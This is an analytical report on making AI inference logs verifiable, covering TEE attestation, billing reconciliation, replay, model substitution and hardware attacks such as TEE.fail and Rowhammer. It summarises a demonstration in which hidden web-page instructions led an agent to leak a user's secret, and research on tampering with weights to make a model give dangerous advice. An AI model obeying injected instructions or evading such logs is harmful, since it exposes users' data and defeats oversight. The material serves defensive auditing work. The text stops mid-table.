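A programming library enforces this order by marking every value that comes from a user. Functions that send data out accept only values that the ledger has confirmed, and each confirmed value can be used only once. A separate tool checks the agent's code for ways around the rule, such as writing private data to a file. Its analysis took about 457 seconds. The tool doesn't cover vLLM, the program that runs the model, so users have to trust that vLLM sends nothing out on its own.

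To read the log, the user sends a nonce. The ledger signs the user's identity, the nonce and *n*, the number of that user's latest declaration. It also provides signed evidence of each record's contents and number. The user checks that records 1 to *n* are all there. If the provider withholds the last few records, the user can tell because *n* includes them. The user rejects an old copy of the ledger's reply because it contains the wrong nonce.

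CORDE prevents a split view by giving each ledger its own key pair, created inside the TEE. An inference service is tied to one ledger's public key for as long as it runs. Before sending any data, the user uses attestation to check which key that is, and later accepts only records signed under the same key.

The adversary in this design is a service provider who wants to see private data but avoids anything users could detect, because the provider would lose their trust if caught. The provider may alter, delete or roll back the log. Shiina and colleagues assume the TEE hardware works, someone trustworthy has reviewed both programs, and nobody can clone or roll back the ledger's protected state. They exclude leaks through timing and other side channels. They also assume the provider won't declare data in a form only the provider can read, because the suspicious record would remain in the log.

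A provider could destroy the log. If too many of the ledger's machines fail, the old records become unreadable, and the replacement ledger has a different key. Users get an error rather than a false history, but they can't tell whether the failure was sabotage or an accident. A provider with something serious to hide might prefer an unexplained outage to leaving the records readable, so an auditor should decide in advance how to treat a lost log.

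Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on Microsoft's cloud, with an H100 running the model Qwen3-32B and three machines running the ledger. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks through simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify:

| Measurement | Without CORDE | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 s | 154.34 s |
| Tasks completed successfully | 96 of 723 | 96 of 723 |
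| External calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Average time per declaration | – | 43 ms |

The increase of 0.44% is small partly because the tasks are long. If the software logged a response that took one second to generate, an extra 43 milliseconds would increase the total time by about 4%.

The researchers also checked the log's completeness against records from the servers that received the agent's calls. Those servers recorded 13,402 requests, and each matched exactly one declaration in the log. When the researchers made the ledger fail, the corresponding data didn't leave the CVM. These tests aren't a formal proof, as Shiina and colleagues acknowledge, but comparing the log with outside servers' records is a much better test than checking the log against itself.

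In a demonstration, hidden instructions on a web page tricked the agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address while the agent was looking up a café's opening hours. The agent's answer gave only the opening hours, but the declaration contained the full outgoing address, including the secret, so the user could discover the leak.

The three-machine ledger handled about 880 declarations per second. Raising the number of simultaneous clients from 64 to 256 barely changed this rate, but the 95th-percentile delay rose from 153 to 399 milliseconds. A busier service would need several ledgers, and Shiina and colleagues suggest giving each tenant its own. This works for users, who need only their own records, but a regulator who wanted all the records would need a complete list of ledgers and a way to check that none was missing.

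Logging before release also protects only people who check which software they are using. A careful customer won't send request 1042 to a server that fails attestation, but when the operator uses the model itself, there may be no outside customer to check.

### Receipts held by customers

A customer who keeps the receipt for request 1042 can ask the operator for an inclusion proof. If the operator can't provide one, the customer has signed evidence of an inference that is missing from the log.

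Checking receipts can expose omitted records even if few customers do it. Suppose customers check a random share *p* of their receipts and the operator omits *k* records. The chance that nobody notices is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If customers check 1% of receipts, the operator has a 37% chance of hiding all of 100 omissions and a 0.7% chance of hiding all of 500. Customers' software could also reject any answer that arrives without an inclusion proof. This would raise *p* to nearly 100%, but the log would have to produce proofs quickly.

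The calculation assumes that the operator can't predict which customers will check for their records. In practice, the operator could omit only the records of customers who never check. Customers who use model M for something illegal also have no reason to complain about missing records, and a regulator may care most about their requests.

### Reconciling the log with the bill

Customers usually pay by the token, so the bill is another record of what the model did. But matching totals don't prove that the log is complete. If two calls cost the same, a dishonest seller can list one call's receipt twice and leave out the other's, and the total will still be correct and every signature valid.

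Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, describe TokenProv, a system designed to catch this and also published in November 2026. It is meant for agent services with four parties: the user, a harness (the program that turns the user's request into model calls), a broker that chooses a provider for each call, and the provider that runs the model. The record builds up as follows:

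1. The user signs an authorisation that limits the models, the number of calls and the total cost.
2. The harness gives each call a new ID and signs a description of it.
3. The harness and the broker both sign when the call passes between them. The broker and the provider do the same, and each party keeps a copy of these signed handoffs.
4. The provider signs a receipt with the token counts and the charge.
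5. The broker and the harness sign the final bill, which includes the root of a Merkle tree of the handoffs and receipts, and add it to an append-only ledger.

The auditor then counts the receipts for each call. If *N*(*c*) is the number of receipts on the bill for call *c*, the rule is:

- *N*(*c*) = 1 if the auditor has a signed handoff showing that a provider accepted call *c*
- *N*(*c*) = 0 otherwise

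The auditor expects a count of 1 for each receipt, but gets 2 if a receipt is listed twice and 0 if it is omitted. The auditor also recomputes the bill from the individual charges. Anyone who kept a signed handoff can send it directly to the auditor, so leaving a call off the bill risks detection as long as one party is willing to reveal the handoff.

Du and colleagues allow the adversary to control any combination of the harness, the broker and the providers, including their signing keys. They assume that the user is honest and keeps the authorisation, the response and the bill, and that the ledger works. They prove that a bill that passes the audit is correct relative to the evidence the auditor has. The proof doesn't cover calls for which the auditor receives no evidence.

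TokenProv was tested on five models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs. Throughput was 94.4% to 107.4% of the same service's throughput without protection. TokenProv can't plausibly make a model faster, so the range mostly reflects variation on shared hardware. Processing other than the model's own work took 54 to 66 milliseconds during a request with eight model calls, which is a more direct and useful measure of the overhead. The evidence took up about 140 KiB per request, or roughly 143 GB for a million requests.

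In the main security test, an attacker had up to 16 attempts in each of 100 rounds to get a false but validly signed bill accepted. A simple log that authenticated only individual records accepted the first attempt in every round. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempts. A comparison system that checked the handoffs and matched receipts to calls, but did not use TokenProv's full protocol, also rejected them all. This suggests that comparing different parties' records provides most of the protection against these attacks.

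TokenProv is also meant to show that the token counts came from a run of the right model, using either a TEE or a cryptographic proof. In the tests, however, the proofs checked only the accounting data, the arithmetic of the charges and the match with the request's digest, not the model's computation. The TEE test measured only how much longer signing takes with a protected key than with an ordinary one, about 0.23 milliseconds per receipt.

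Providers can delay the proofs until someone asks for an audit. For a request with eight calls, this cut the processing before the audit from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds, but the total work stayed about the same. The provider therefore saves time only on requests that nobody audits. With 10% of requests audited, proving and checking took about 124 milliseconds per request on average.

The tests of collusion are the most relevant to an inference log:

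| Who colluded | What they did | Audits passed |
|---|---|---|
| Broker and provider | Substituted evidence from another call | 0 of 500 |
| Harness and broker | Hid a call | 500 of 500 |
| Harness, broker and provider | Presented one consistent set of records | 500 of 500 |

When the broker and the provider colluded, a handoff that the harness had signed contradicted them. In the other two cases, the auditor had no conflicting handoff to find. With an ordinary chatbot, one company may well act as harness, broker and provider, so it wouldn't need to collude with anyone. A customer loses no money on a call that isn't on the bill, but a regulator looking for unreported use of a model would miss that call.

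Billing records also omit free requests and the operator's own use. Network records could cover some of these if someone independent of the operator controls the meter. Heavy traffic to a server with no log entries would suggest a large hidden service. A single missing entry is harder to detect, because one connection can carry many requests, encryption hides how many, and a job that runs entirely inside the data centre may never cross the metered link.

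### Three times for one inference

Entry 1042 has a time of 14:03, but an auditor may come across three different times for the same inference:

| Event | Example | Source of the time | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 09:00 | The verifier | The hardware and software passed the check then |
| Inference | 14:03 | The serving software's clock | Only that the software wrote this time |
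| Arrival at an outside log | 14:06 | The log's keeper | The record existed by then |

The attestation is five hours older than the inference because servers typically attest only at start-up.

If the log is independent, the operator doesn't control the arrival time, so an auditor can use it as the latest time at which anyone could have signed the record. A dishonest signer can replace the record until it arrives, which could be three minutes after the inference, or up to a day if the operator uploads records once a night. The auditor should therefore set a maximum delay and treat late entries as weaker evidence.

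A record can show that it was signed after a given time only if it contains something that nobody could have known before then. Tsyrulnikov mentions epoch markers as one option, which are fresh values that a trusted source issues at intervals, but the current receipt has no field for them. If a record contains the 14:00 marker and reaches the log at 14:06, someone signed it between those times. This dates only the signature, because the software could have computed the response hours before signing it.

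### Replay and the limits of a nonce

In a replay, someone presents an old but genuine record as a new one. Suppose a factory asks model M every morning whether a standard set of readings is safe. On Tuesday, to save money, the operator doesn't run the model and returns Monday's answer with Monday's receipt. The signature is valid, and both digests match because the request and the response are the same as Monday's.

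The factory should be able to detect this by checking the time in the receipt. Tsyrulnikov's rule is to accept a receipt only if its time is no older than a chosen limit and no later than the present, with a small allowance for differences between clocks. But compromised software can sign receipts in advance with future times. The check also doesn't help an auditor much six months later, who has to rely on the outside log's time instead.

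The factory could also keep a list of receipt IDs and reject any it has seen before. This check fails if the operator gives the same receipt to two customers who asked the same question, because each sees it only once. The customers can discover the duplicate if they compare IDs or if the log shows how many answers each receipt covers.

If the factory sends a nonce with each request, it can detect both kinds of replay, because neither Monday's receipt nor another customer's will contain the nonce for the current request.

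However, the nonce is evidence of when the receipt was signed only for the party that chose it. The factory knows that it picked the value at 14:02, so the software must have signed the receipt after that. An auditor who reads the receipt in December sees 32 random-looking bytes and cannot tell when they were chosen. The operator and a friendly customer could have made up both the nonce and the receipt in November.

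The factory could make its nonce more convincing by hashing a random value together with the latest root of an independent log. If it keeps both inputs, the auditor can later recompute the nonce from them and look up when the log published that root. The receipt can't be older than the root. The random value keeps the nonce unique to the factory's request, since anyone can use the public root.

### What EU law requires

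The EU's AI Act requires some operators to have logs, but the requirement is much looser than anything described here. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. The level of traceability must suit the system's purpose.

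The article has more specific requirements for certain biometric identification systems. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act contains nothing about signatures, digests, attestation or independent timestamps. An ordinary log file could satisfy its wording if it recorded the right events. The logging duty also applies only to high-risk systems, so many uses of a general chatbot may fall outside it. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a software project's guide to compliance.

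These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the wording of Articles 12 and 19 unchanged but changed the dates when the rules for high-risk systems take effect. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component.

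Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Commission may also limit the logging duty for some products covered by other EU safety laws if those laws provide equivalent protection.

The amended Act deals with missing records through legal powers rather than cryptography. For the AI systems it supervises directly, the European Union's AI Office can inspect an operator's premises, copy its records, order it to preserve data, and fine it for supplying incomplete information. An inspector with these powers could look for a server that keeps no log, which an inclusion proof would not reveal.

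## Whether attested software means the stated model ran

Suppose the hardware is sound, the receipt key has never left the CVM, and entry 1042 has a valid signature. The auditor then knows which software signed the entry, and the entry contains a digest of model M's files. To conclude that model M produced the response, the auditor needs five premises:

1. The measured software is the published software.
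2. It loaded the model files that it hashed.
3. It sent request 1042 to that model.
4. Nothing changed the weights or the code afterwards.
5. It recorded what actually happened.

If all five hold, inference integrity holds too, except for chance errors in the GPU's arithmetic. Attestation directly supports only the first, because measurement happens when a component loads. Matching digests are evidence of load-time integrity, meaning that the right code and data went into memory. Start-up digests are not evidence of run-time integrity, which means that the code and data stayed the same and the program followed its intended steps.

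Linux can keep measuring after start-up by hashing files as programs open them, and Intel calls the registers that hold these digests "runtime" measurement registers. The name can mislead, because each digest describes a file when a program opened it, not what the program did afterwards.

### Code that outsiders can rebuild

A measurement is only as informative as the reference value beside it. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, distinguishes three situations:

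| What the auditor can get | Source of the reference value | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Source code with a reproducible build | The auditor builds the program and hashes it | The server loaded the program that this source code produces |
| The finished program without its source | The auditor hashes the program | The server loaded this program, which the auditor can test |
| Only a digest | The developer | The server loaded something with this digest |

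In a reproducible build, the same source code always produces the same bytes. Many builds aren't reproducible, for example because they store the time of the build in the program. The auditor's digest would then differ from the server's even if nobody had tampered with anything.

Large commercial services would probably be in the last row, since they keep their serving software private. A bare digest can still show that the software was the same on Tuesday as on Monday, so the operator can't change it unnoticed. But that software could send every tenth request to a smaller model, and the auditor couldn't tell.

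Imamura proposes a way for a developer to prove something about secret code without revealing it. It uses two public programs, each running in a TEE:

1. The build program takes the secret source code and builds it. It then issues an attested statement that links the source code's digest to the finished program's measurement.
2. The audit program runs agreed checks on the same source code and issues a statement that links the digest to the results.
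3. The auditor confirms that both statements refer to the same source code and build settings, and that the measurement matches the running server.

The auditor has to trust the two public programs and the TEE hardware, but not the developer, whom Imamura treats as the adversary. The server's build doesn't have to be reproducible. However, the developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the auditor should decide in advance which checks to require. Libraries that the server loads while running may also change without changing the audited program, so they need to be measured separately.

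The prototype covers only the audit step. It checks a Python script's syntax, scans the script with a security tool called Bandit, and commits to the results in an Intel quote. This shows that a TEE can attest to audit results, but it's little evidence that an automated audit would catch a server that quietly substitutes a cheaper model. Bandit looks for insecure programming patterns, and code that substitutes a model needn't contain any. Detecting the substitution would require a check written for that purpose.

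### Approved code with a fault in it

Published software can have bugs, and attestation will not reveal them because the faulty program still matches its published measurement. The bugs Anthropic described in its postmortem were of this kind. If its servers had been attested, the faulty versions would presumably have been the approved ones.

In August 2026, NVIDIA patched a serious flaw in its NemoClaw software. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), researchers had used the flaw to reach Ollama, a program that runs AI models, and make a lasting change to a model's behaviour. An attested server running the unpatched version would have matched its reference value until someone withdrew that value.

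When a flaw in attested software becomes public, older log entries become harder to assess. If request 1042 ran in March and the flaw became public in August, the auditor has to decide whether anyone could have exploited it in March. The measurement can at least show which version was running, so the auditor can find all the entries the flaw affects.

### From the disk to the GPU

The model digest in entry 1042 is most useful if model M is public, because the auditor can download M and compute its digest. If the weights are secret, the digest shows only whether two entries refer to the same files. The auditor can't tell whether those files are the model the operator advertises.

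Imamura describes how open-source serving software can help when the weights are secret. If the software is also attested, the auditor can read the code that computes the weights' digest and puts it in the attestation evidence, so the operator can't simply type in a different digest. The developer could also run a benchmark on the same weights in a TEE and publish an attested score for that digest.

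NVIDIA describes a safeguard in which a model's owner can encrypt the model's files and release the decryption key only to a CVM that has passed attestation. This keeps unapproved software from decrypting M, but it doesn't show that approved software uses M for every request once it has the key.

The software must also load the same bytes that it hashed. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, the host, which controls the disk, could swap the file between the two reads. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The software can avoid it by reading the file once into the CVM's protected memory, hashing those bytes and sending the same bytes to the GPU. Software that uses either method can have a valid measurement, so the auditor has to read the code to find out which one the operator used.

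In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose hashing the weights on the GPU, where the model runs. They arrange the digests in a Merkle tree, so when one layer changes, the software has to rehash only that part. Hashing a 100 GB model can take several minutes on a CPU, but they expect it to take only seconds on a GPU.

Some of their claims are hard to accept as stated. They mention a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would require hashing more than 1 TB per second. They give a GPU's memory bandwidth as only 1–2 TB per second, so the delay looks more like a goal than a realistic figure for hashing a whole model. They also write that hashing on the GPU eliminates the gap between check and use. It does remove the copying step between the two, but anyone who can write to the GPU's memory after the check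 can still change the weights.

The design also lacks hardware attestation. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs expect to add it with TDX Connect, Intel's version of the direct device assignment described earlier. Until then, anyone relying on a digest from the GPU still has to trust the serving software, and the digest's main advantage is speed.

### Compressed models and adapters

A server can load the files it hashed and still run a different model. Quantisation stores weights at lower precision, which saves memory and often makes a model faster. If the software hashes M's original files and then quantises the weights in memory, entry 1042 contains the correct digest of M even though the server used the quantised version to answer the request.

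How much lower precision affects accuracy depends on the model and the task. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model scored 58.9% at 16-bit precision and between 48.6% and 52.6% in three set-ups at 4-bit precision. The 4-bit versions also had a different context size, so precision may not explain the whole difference. A customer who paid for the 16-bit model would still have reason to complain.

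*Attestable Audits* solves this by attesting the conversion. A program in a TEE quantises the original model, hashes both versions and publishes an attestation that links the two digests. The log can then contain the digest of the version that ran, and the auditor can trace that digest back to M.

Attesting a model's quantisation adds little time. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for attesting operations on large language models, including training, fine-tuning, quantisation and inference. Quantising Llama-3.1-8B took 773.84 seconds without the framework's measurements and 812.92 seconds with them, about 5% more. An operator needs to quantise and attest each model only once.

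Adapters cause a similar problem. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original files. Suppose the operator attaches one that makes model M recommend a sponsor's products. The digest of M's files stays the same, so the auditor sees nothing unusual in entry 1042.

Spoczynski and Melara argue that a verifier needs evidence about the base model, the adapter and the link between them. PAL\*M can attest fine-tuning that starts from an existing adapter, but its definition of a single inference has no separate field for an adapter. An operator would have to have the software hash the adapter as part of the model, or extend the record to include it. The auditor should also check that the software can't load an adapter without recording it, since otherwise the adapter field could be empty even when an adapter was used.

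### Linking the request to the model

A server may hold several models at once. If its log lists the digests of M and a smaller model, the auditor knows both were available, but not which one answered request 1042. The choice may depend on a configuration file outside the measured software, so the operator could edit that file without changing any measurement.

PAL\*M puts the digests for one inference into the same piece of evidence. Let *q* be the query, *r* the response, *M* the model, *T* its tokenizer and *h* a hash function. The claim and the evidence are:

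- Claim: *r* = *M*(*T*(*q*))
- Evidence: *h*(*q*), *h*(*M*), *h*(*T*), *h*(*r*) and the GPU's attestation result

For a conversation, the software also hashes the history, because the model's input includes the earlier messages as well as the new one. If request 1042 was the fifth message in a chat, a record of that message alone would leave out most of the input.

The evidence goes into the custom field of an Intel quote. The auditor checks the quote and the software's measurement, then reads the code to confirm that it computes the digests from the data it used. The claim that the stated model ran still depends on the code, but this code has a narrower task than a complete commercial server, and outsiders could review it more easily.

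Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the framework on an Intel CVM with one H100:

| Model | One prompt, without and with PAL\*M | Session of 50 prompts, without and with PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.54 s → 43.31 s | 227.02 s → 256.19 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.09 s → 40.55 s | 471.22 s → 489.69 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.40 s → 29.94 s | 232.70 s → 249.37 s |

The total time for Llama-3.1-8B nearly tripled with one prompt but rose by only about 13% with a session of 50 prompts, slightly more than the "<11%" that the paper's summary gives for common operations. Most of the extra time went into hashing the model, which took about 27 seconds for one prompt and 28 for the session. The text of the conversation made almost no difference.

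A server that keeps M loaded all day could hash it once in the morning and spread those 27 seconds over thousands of requests. The digest would then describe the model as it was in the morning, and the auditor would rely more on the assumption that nothing changed it afterwards.

The researchers also used Tamarin, a tool for verifying security protocols, to prove that, under their assumptions, an attacker who controls the host can't forge or replay the evidence. The proof treats the GPU and the CVM as a single trusted unit, so it doesn't address the weak points in the link between them. It also covers only the protocol, not the prototype's code. The framework assumes that the model fits in the GPU's memory, which rules out the largest models for now.

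*Attestable Audits* also links each response to a safety test. First, a TEE runs the audit code on the model, using the test data, and publishes an attested score. Later, the server's software loads the model, compares its digest with the audited model's and stops if they differ. Each response comes with an attestation covering the model, prompt, response and score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran the model on a CPU in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU server. They report that CPU inference cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that figure is for a CPU without an enclave. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The design is more promising than the prototype, because confidential GPUs are far faster than CPUs and an operator might use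 the slow version just for the audit.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could audit the quantised model and deploy the full one, using the attested conversion to argue that the audit is a good approximation. The attestation proves that the quantised model came from the full one, but it doesn't prove that they behave alike. The difference in their MMLU scores is a reason for caution.

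### Changes after loading

The premise that nothing changes after loading is the hardest to support with measurements. Researchers have demonstrated several kinds of change that do not alter the model's files, so the files' digests stay the same.

The change can come from inside the serving software. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe a laboratory test in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory to corrupt its answers. They work for Stealthium, which sells a tool for detecting such changes. Confidential mode wouldn't help against this, because the module runs in the same protected environment as the model. If the module was present at start-up, its digest should be part of the measurement, but a reviewer still has to notice what the module does. If the server downloads modules later, the start-up measurement may not cover them.

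The change can also come from the infrastructure under the model. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration it had carried out with NVIDIA. According to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the aim was to show how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it.

The Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, describes two results from Eclypsium. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised its estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Such an attack can take less than a minute, and users don't notice it. Eclypsium used NVIDIA's platform but says the problem isn't specific to NVIDIA. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the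 findings.

Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), uses the term "integrity gap" for the difference between what a server loaded and what is producing answers. The difference can be in the weights, the adapters or the operator's standing instructions. Many layers of a server can affect these, including its firmware, memory controllers and management processors. Geller (2026) writes in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the host machine is the easiest to attack. In one of Eclypsium's examples, a subtle change makes a model more likely to write insecure code.

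NVIDIA replied that strong memory-access protections block this kind of attack. Confidential mode is meant to provide them by stopping the host from writing to CVM or GPU memory. The demonstration is therefore strong evidence against trusting a model digest from an ordinary server, but weaker evidence against trusting one from a correctly configured confidential server, where an attacker would first have to get inside the CVM or find a flaw in its protection.

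Attackers can also change weights by flipping bits, using one program's memory activity to disturb bits that it has no permission to write. An attack called GPUHammer did this on NVIDIA's workstation GPU, the RTX A6000, according to University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. In the case reported in Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*, changing a single bit in one of a model's weights could reduce its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Cloud services where several customers share a GPU are most at risk.

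NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can detect and repair small errors. But *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, August 2026) described an attack that worked despite error correction and gave the attacker full control of the host.

Two other teams had already used bit flips on GPUs of the same generation to take over the host's memory. That attack works only if the IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory a device can reach, is off. Schneier (2026) notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that it is off by default in the start-up settings.

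These results don't transfer directly to GPU G. The attacked cards predate NVIDIA's confidential mode and use a different type of memory from the H100. An attested GPU also normally belongs to one CVM at a time, so another customer's virtual machine can't run programs on it. For an inference log, a small change is probably more worrying than a large one, because customers would soon notice a model whose accuracy had fallen to 0.1% but might never notice one that gave bad advice on a single subject.

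An operator could look for changed weights by hashing them again while the server is running. At the speed Chantasantitam and colleagues measured, hashing Llama-3.1-8B once an hour would take less than 1% of the hour. The reference hash would have to be computed from the weights as they are stored in GPU memory, because quantising or rearranging them changes their bytes. An attacker who restored the original weights before each check would go undetected, so the checks should run at unpredictable times.

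### Programs that leave their intended path

An attacker may be able to make a program run its instructions in the wrong order without changing its stored code, for example by sending input that exploits a bug. Control-flow attestation is meant to detect this by recording the path the program takes and comparing it with a map of permitted paths.

Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, extend this technique to programs that use a CPU and a GPU together. Most of the researchers work at NVIDIA. They identify five kinds of attack:

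| Attack | What WarpGuard checks |
|---|---|
| Diverting the program on the CPU | The path of the CPU program |
| Diverting a program on the GPU | The path of the GPU program |
| Altering a GPU program before it starts | The program's digest at launch |
| Starting a different but legitimate GPU program | Which programs may start at that point in the CPU's code |
| Starting the right program with the wrong launch settings | Which settings are allowed at that point |

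Substituting one legitimate program for another is especially relevant to an inference log. Suppose a server has approved programs for two models and an attacker makes it start the wrong one. Both programs have valid digests and follow permitted paths. WarpGuard can detect the substitution because it links each GPU program to the place in the CPU's code that started it.

In tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, WarpGuard detected attacks on the GPU program and on the boundary between the CPU and the GPU. The workloads included eight AI inference tasks, and the researchers describe the overhead as moderate. A data-centre server running a large model is much more complex, and these tests don't show that the overhead would be acceptable there.

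WarpGuard also depends on the operating system, the GPU driver and CUDA being trustworthy. An operator who controls those could falsify its records, so WarpGuard would have to run inside an attested CVM to be useful for entry 1042.

WarpGuard is also poorly suited to detecting altered weights. A model generally performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever its weights are. If someone replaced M's weights with those of another model of the same design, the programs could follow the same permitted path but produce different answers. Repeatedly hashing the data would therefore complement control-flow attestation, which checks the code's behaviour.

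### Recording what happened

The last premise is that the log entry matches what happened. Suppose model M is overloaded and the server falls back to a smaller model, but the logging code copies M's digest from the customer's request. The log would look normal. A programmer could easily cause this by accident, by adding the fallback and forgetting to update the logging code.

If a safety filter rewrites the response, the record needs separate digests of the model's output and what the customer received. *AEX* makes a similar allowance for rewritten requests.

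*Attestable Audits* and PAL\*M can put the digests for an inference directly into hardware-signed evidence, without a receipt key, so a thief can't forge these records with a stolen one. But this requires attesting every request, which is slow. In PAL\*M's tests, producing the CPU and GPU evidence took 0.71 to 0.79 seconds for a single inference.

The hardware signs whatever digests the software gives it. If the fallback code supplies the wrong model digest, a quote generated for each request will contain that wrong digest, just as a receipt would. Recomputing the response could expose the error, though small numerical differences between runs make the comparison harder.

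### Correct execution and wrong answers

Inference integrity concerns how a response was produced, so a response can be exactly what the stated model produced and still be false. In the enclave version of *Attestable Audits*, the model answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly (57.4% excluding responses that the researchers couldn't parse), and the system could have issued a valid attestation for every wrong answer.

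The same is true of safety. The model produced toxic text in 2.4% of test cases in a benchmark of conversations with users. An attested score shows a customer that rate, but not whether the response to request 1042 is toxic. The score may also be a poor guide to requests that differ from the test data.

Proof of correct execution is still useful after something has gone wrong. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's operator, who could show a court after an accident that the model driving the car was the one that had passed the audit. If entry 1042 contains dangerous medical advice and all five premises hold, the investigators can rule out a substituted or altered model and concentrate on the model's training, the operator's instructions and what the customer asked.

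## When the operator controls the hardware

An operator who owns a server can open the case, attach equipment to the circuit board and take as long as necessary. That makes physical attacks a serious concern for a regulator, a distrustful customer or a treaty inspector, because the operator is the party they are checking.

### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA promise

A threat model lists the attacks that a product is meant to withstand. The three companies' own documents put the limits in roughly the same place:

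| Company | Inside the threat model | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Malicious host software | Devices inserted between the CPU and its memory |
| AMD | Malicious host software, including start-up firmware | Physical attacks, and side channels that are already known |
| NVIDIA | Software attacks, "basic" physical attacks, rollback and replay | "Sophisticated" physical attacks and denial of service |

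Intel (2025) gives the most precise reason, which is that its server CPUs encrypt memory with a method that offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against someone with physical access. Intel therefore doesn't plan to list such attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. It advises relying parties to check how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

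AMD's position is similar. The company says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. But it sometimes makes exceptions. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it released fixes in December 2025 for a different attack that also requires physical access.

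In NVIDIA's threat model, Nertney and Mandakolathur list devices that tap the CPU's memory among the basic physical attacks that confidential mode should stop. But they also write that the CPU vendors' technology protects the data in that memory, and Intel and AMD exclude this attack from their own threat models. An auditor who read only NVIDIA's document could easily think the attack was covered.

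### Unencrypted paths inside the server

Hopper GPUs send data to each other unencrypted, while Blackwell can encrypt these links. NVIDIA used to describe Hopper differently. In *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) wrote that an attacker might tap NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, and that the GPU encrypts everything entering or leaving it. The 2025 version of the same passage mentions only the connection to the CPU.

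Chrapek and colleagues report that the H100 GPU doesn't encrypt its own memory. This memory is in the same package as the processor, so tapping it should be much harder than tapping the CPU's memory, which plugs into sockets on the circuit board. They write that the Blackwell B100 encrypts both its memory and its links, but no cloud provider offered them a B100 in confidential mode to test. NVIDIA's 2025 white paper confirms only the link encryption.

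NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes protection extending across a whole rack in the newest generation, Vera Rubin. Rack-wide protection should help with models split over many GPUs, but the description is marketing material and gives no threat model.

For entry 1042, the links between GPUs matter more than the memory, because altering traffic on those links could change the answer without affecting the GPUs' attestation. The attacks researchers have published so far target the CPU instead, which is easier and gives the attacker more.

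### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company announced an attack on current server CPUs from Intel and AMD. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, which they also presented as a poster at a 2026 IEEE conference, report these results:

- The equipment cost less than $1,000, using parts from second-hand marketplaces. An earlier estimate for this kind of set-up was about $170,000.
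- They extracted an Intel key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", the best result that Intel's attestation can give. With it, they could certify attestation keys of their own and sign any quote they liked.
- They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA attestation while running with no TEE protection at all.
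- On AMD's newest CPUs, they extracted signing keys from ordinary cryptographic software running inside a CVM.

The researchers told SecurityWeek that they didn't have to break the GPU, because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the confidential virtual machine (CVM). The CPU and GPU reports weren't linked, so an attacker could present a genuine report from elsewhere.

Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had used similar equipment to break Intel's protection on older servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected CPUs as the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6, which were its current server lines. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change how these CPUs encrypt memory, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware does.

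If the operator of GPU G did the same, the five claims in entry 1042 would fare differently:

| Claim | What remains of it |
|---|---|
| The entry is unaltered since signing | Only what an outside copy or saved digest can show |
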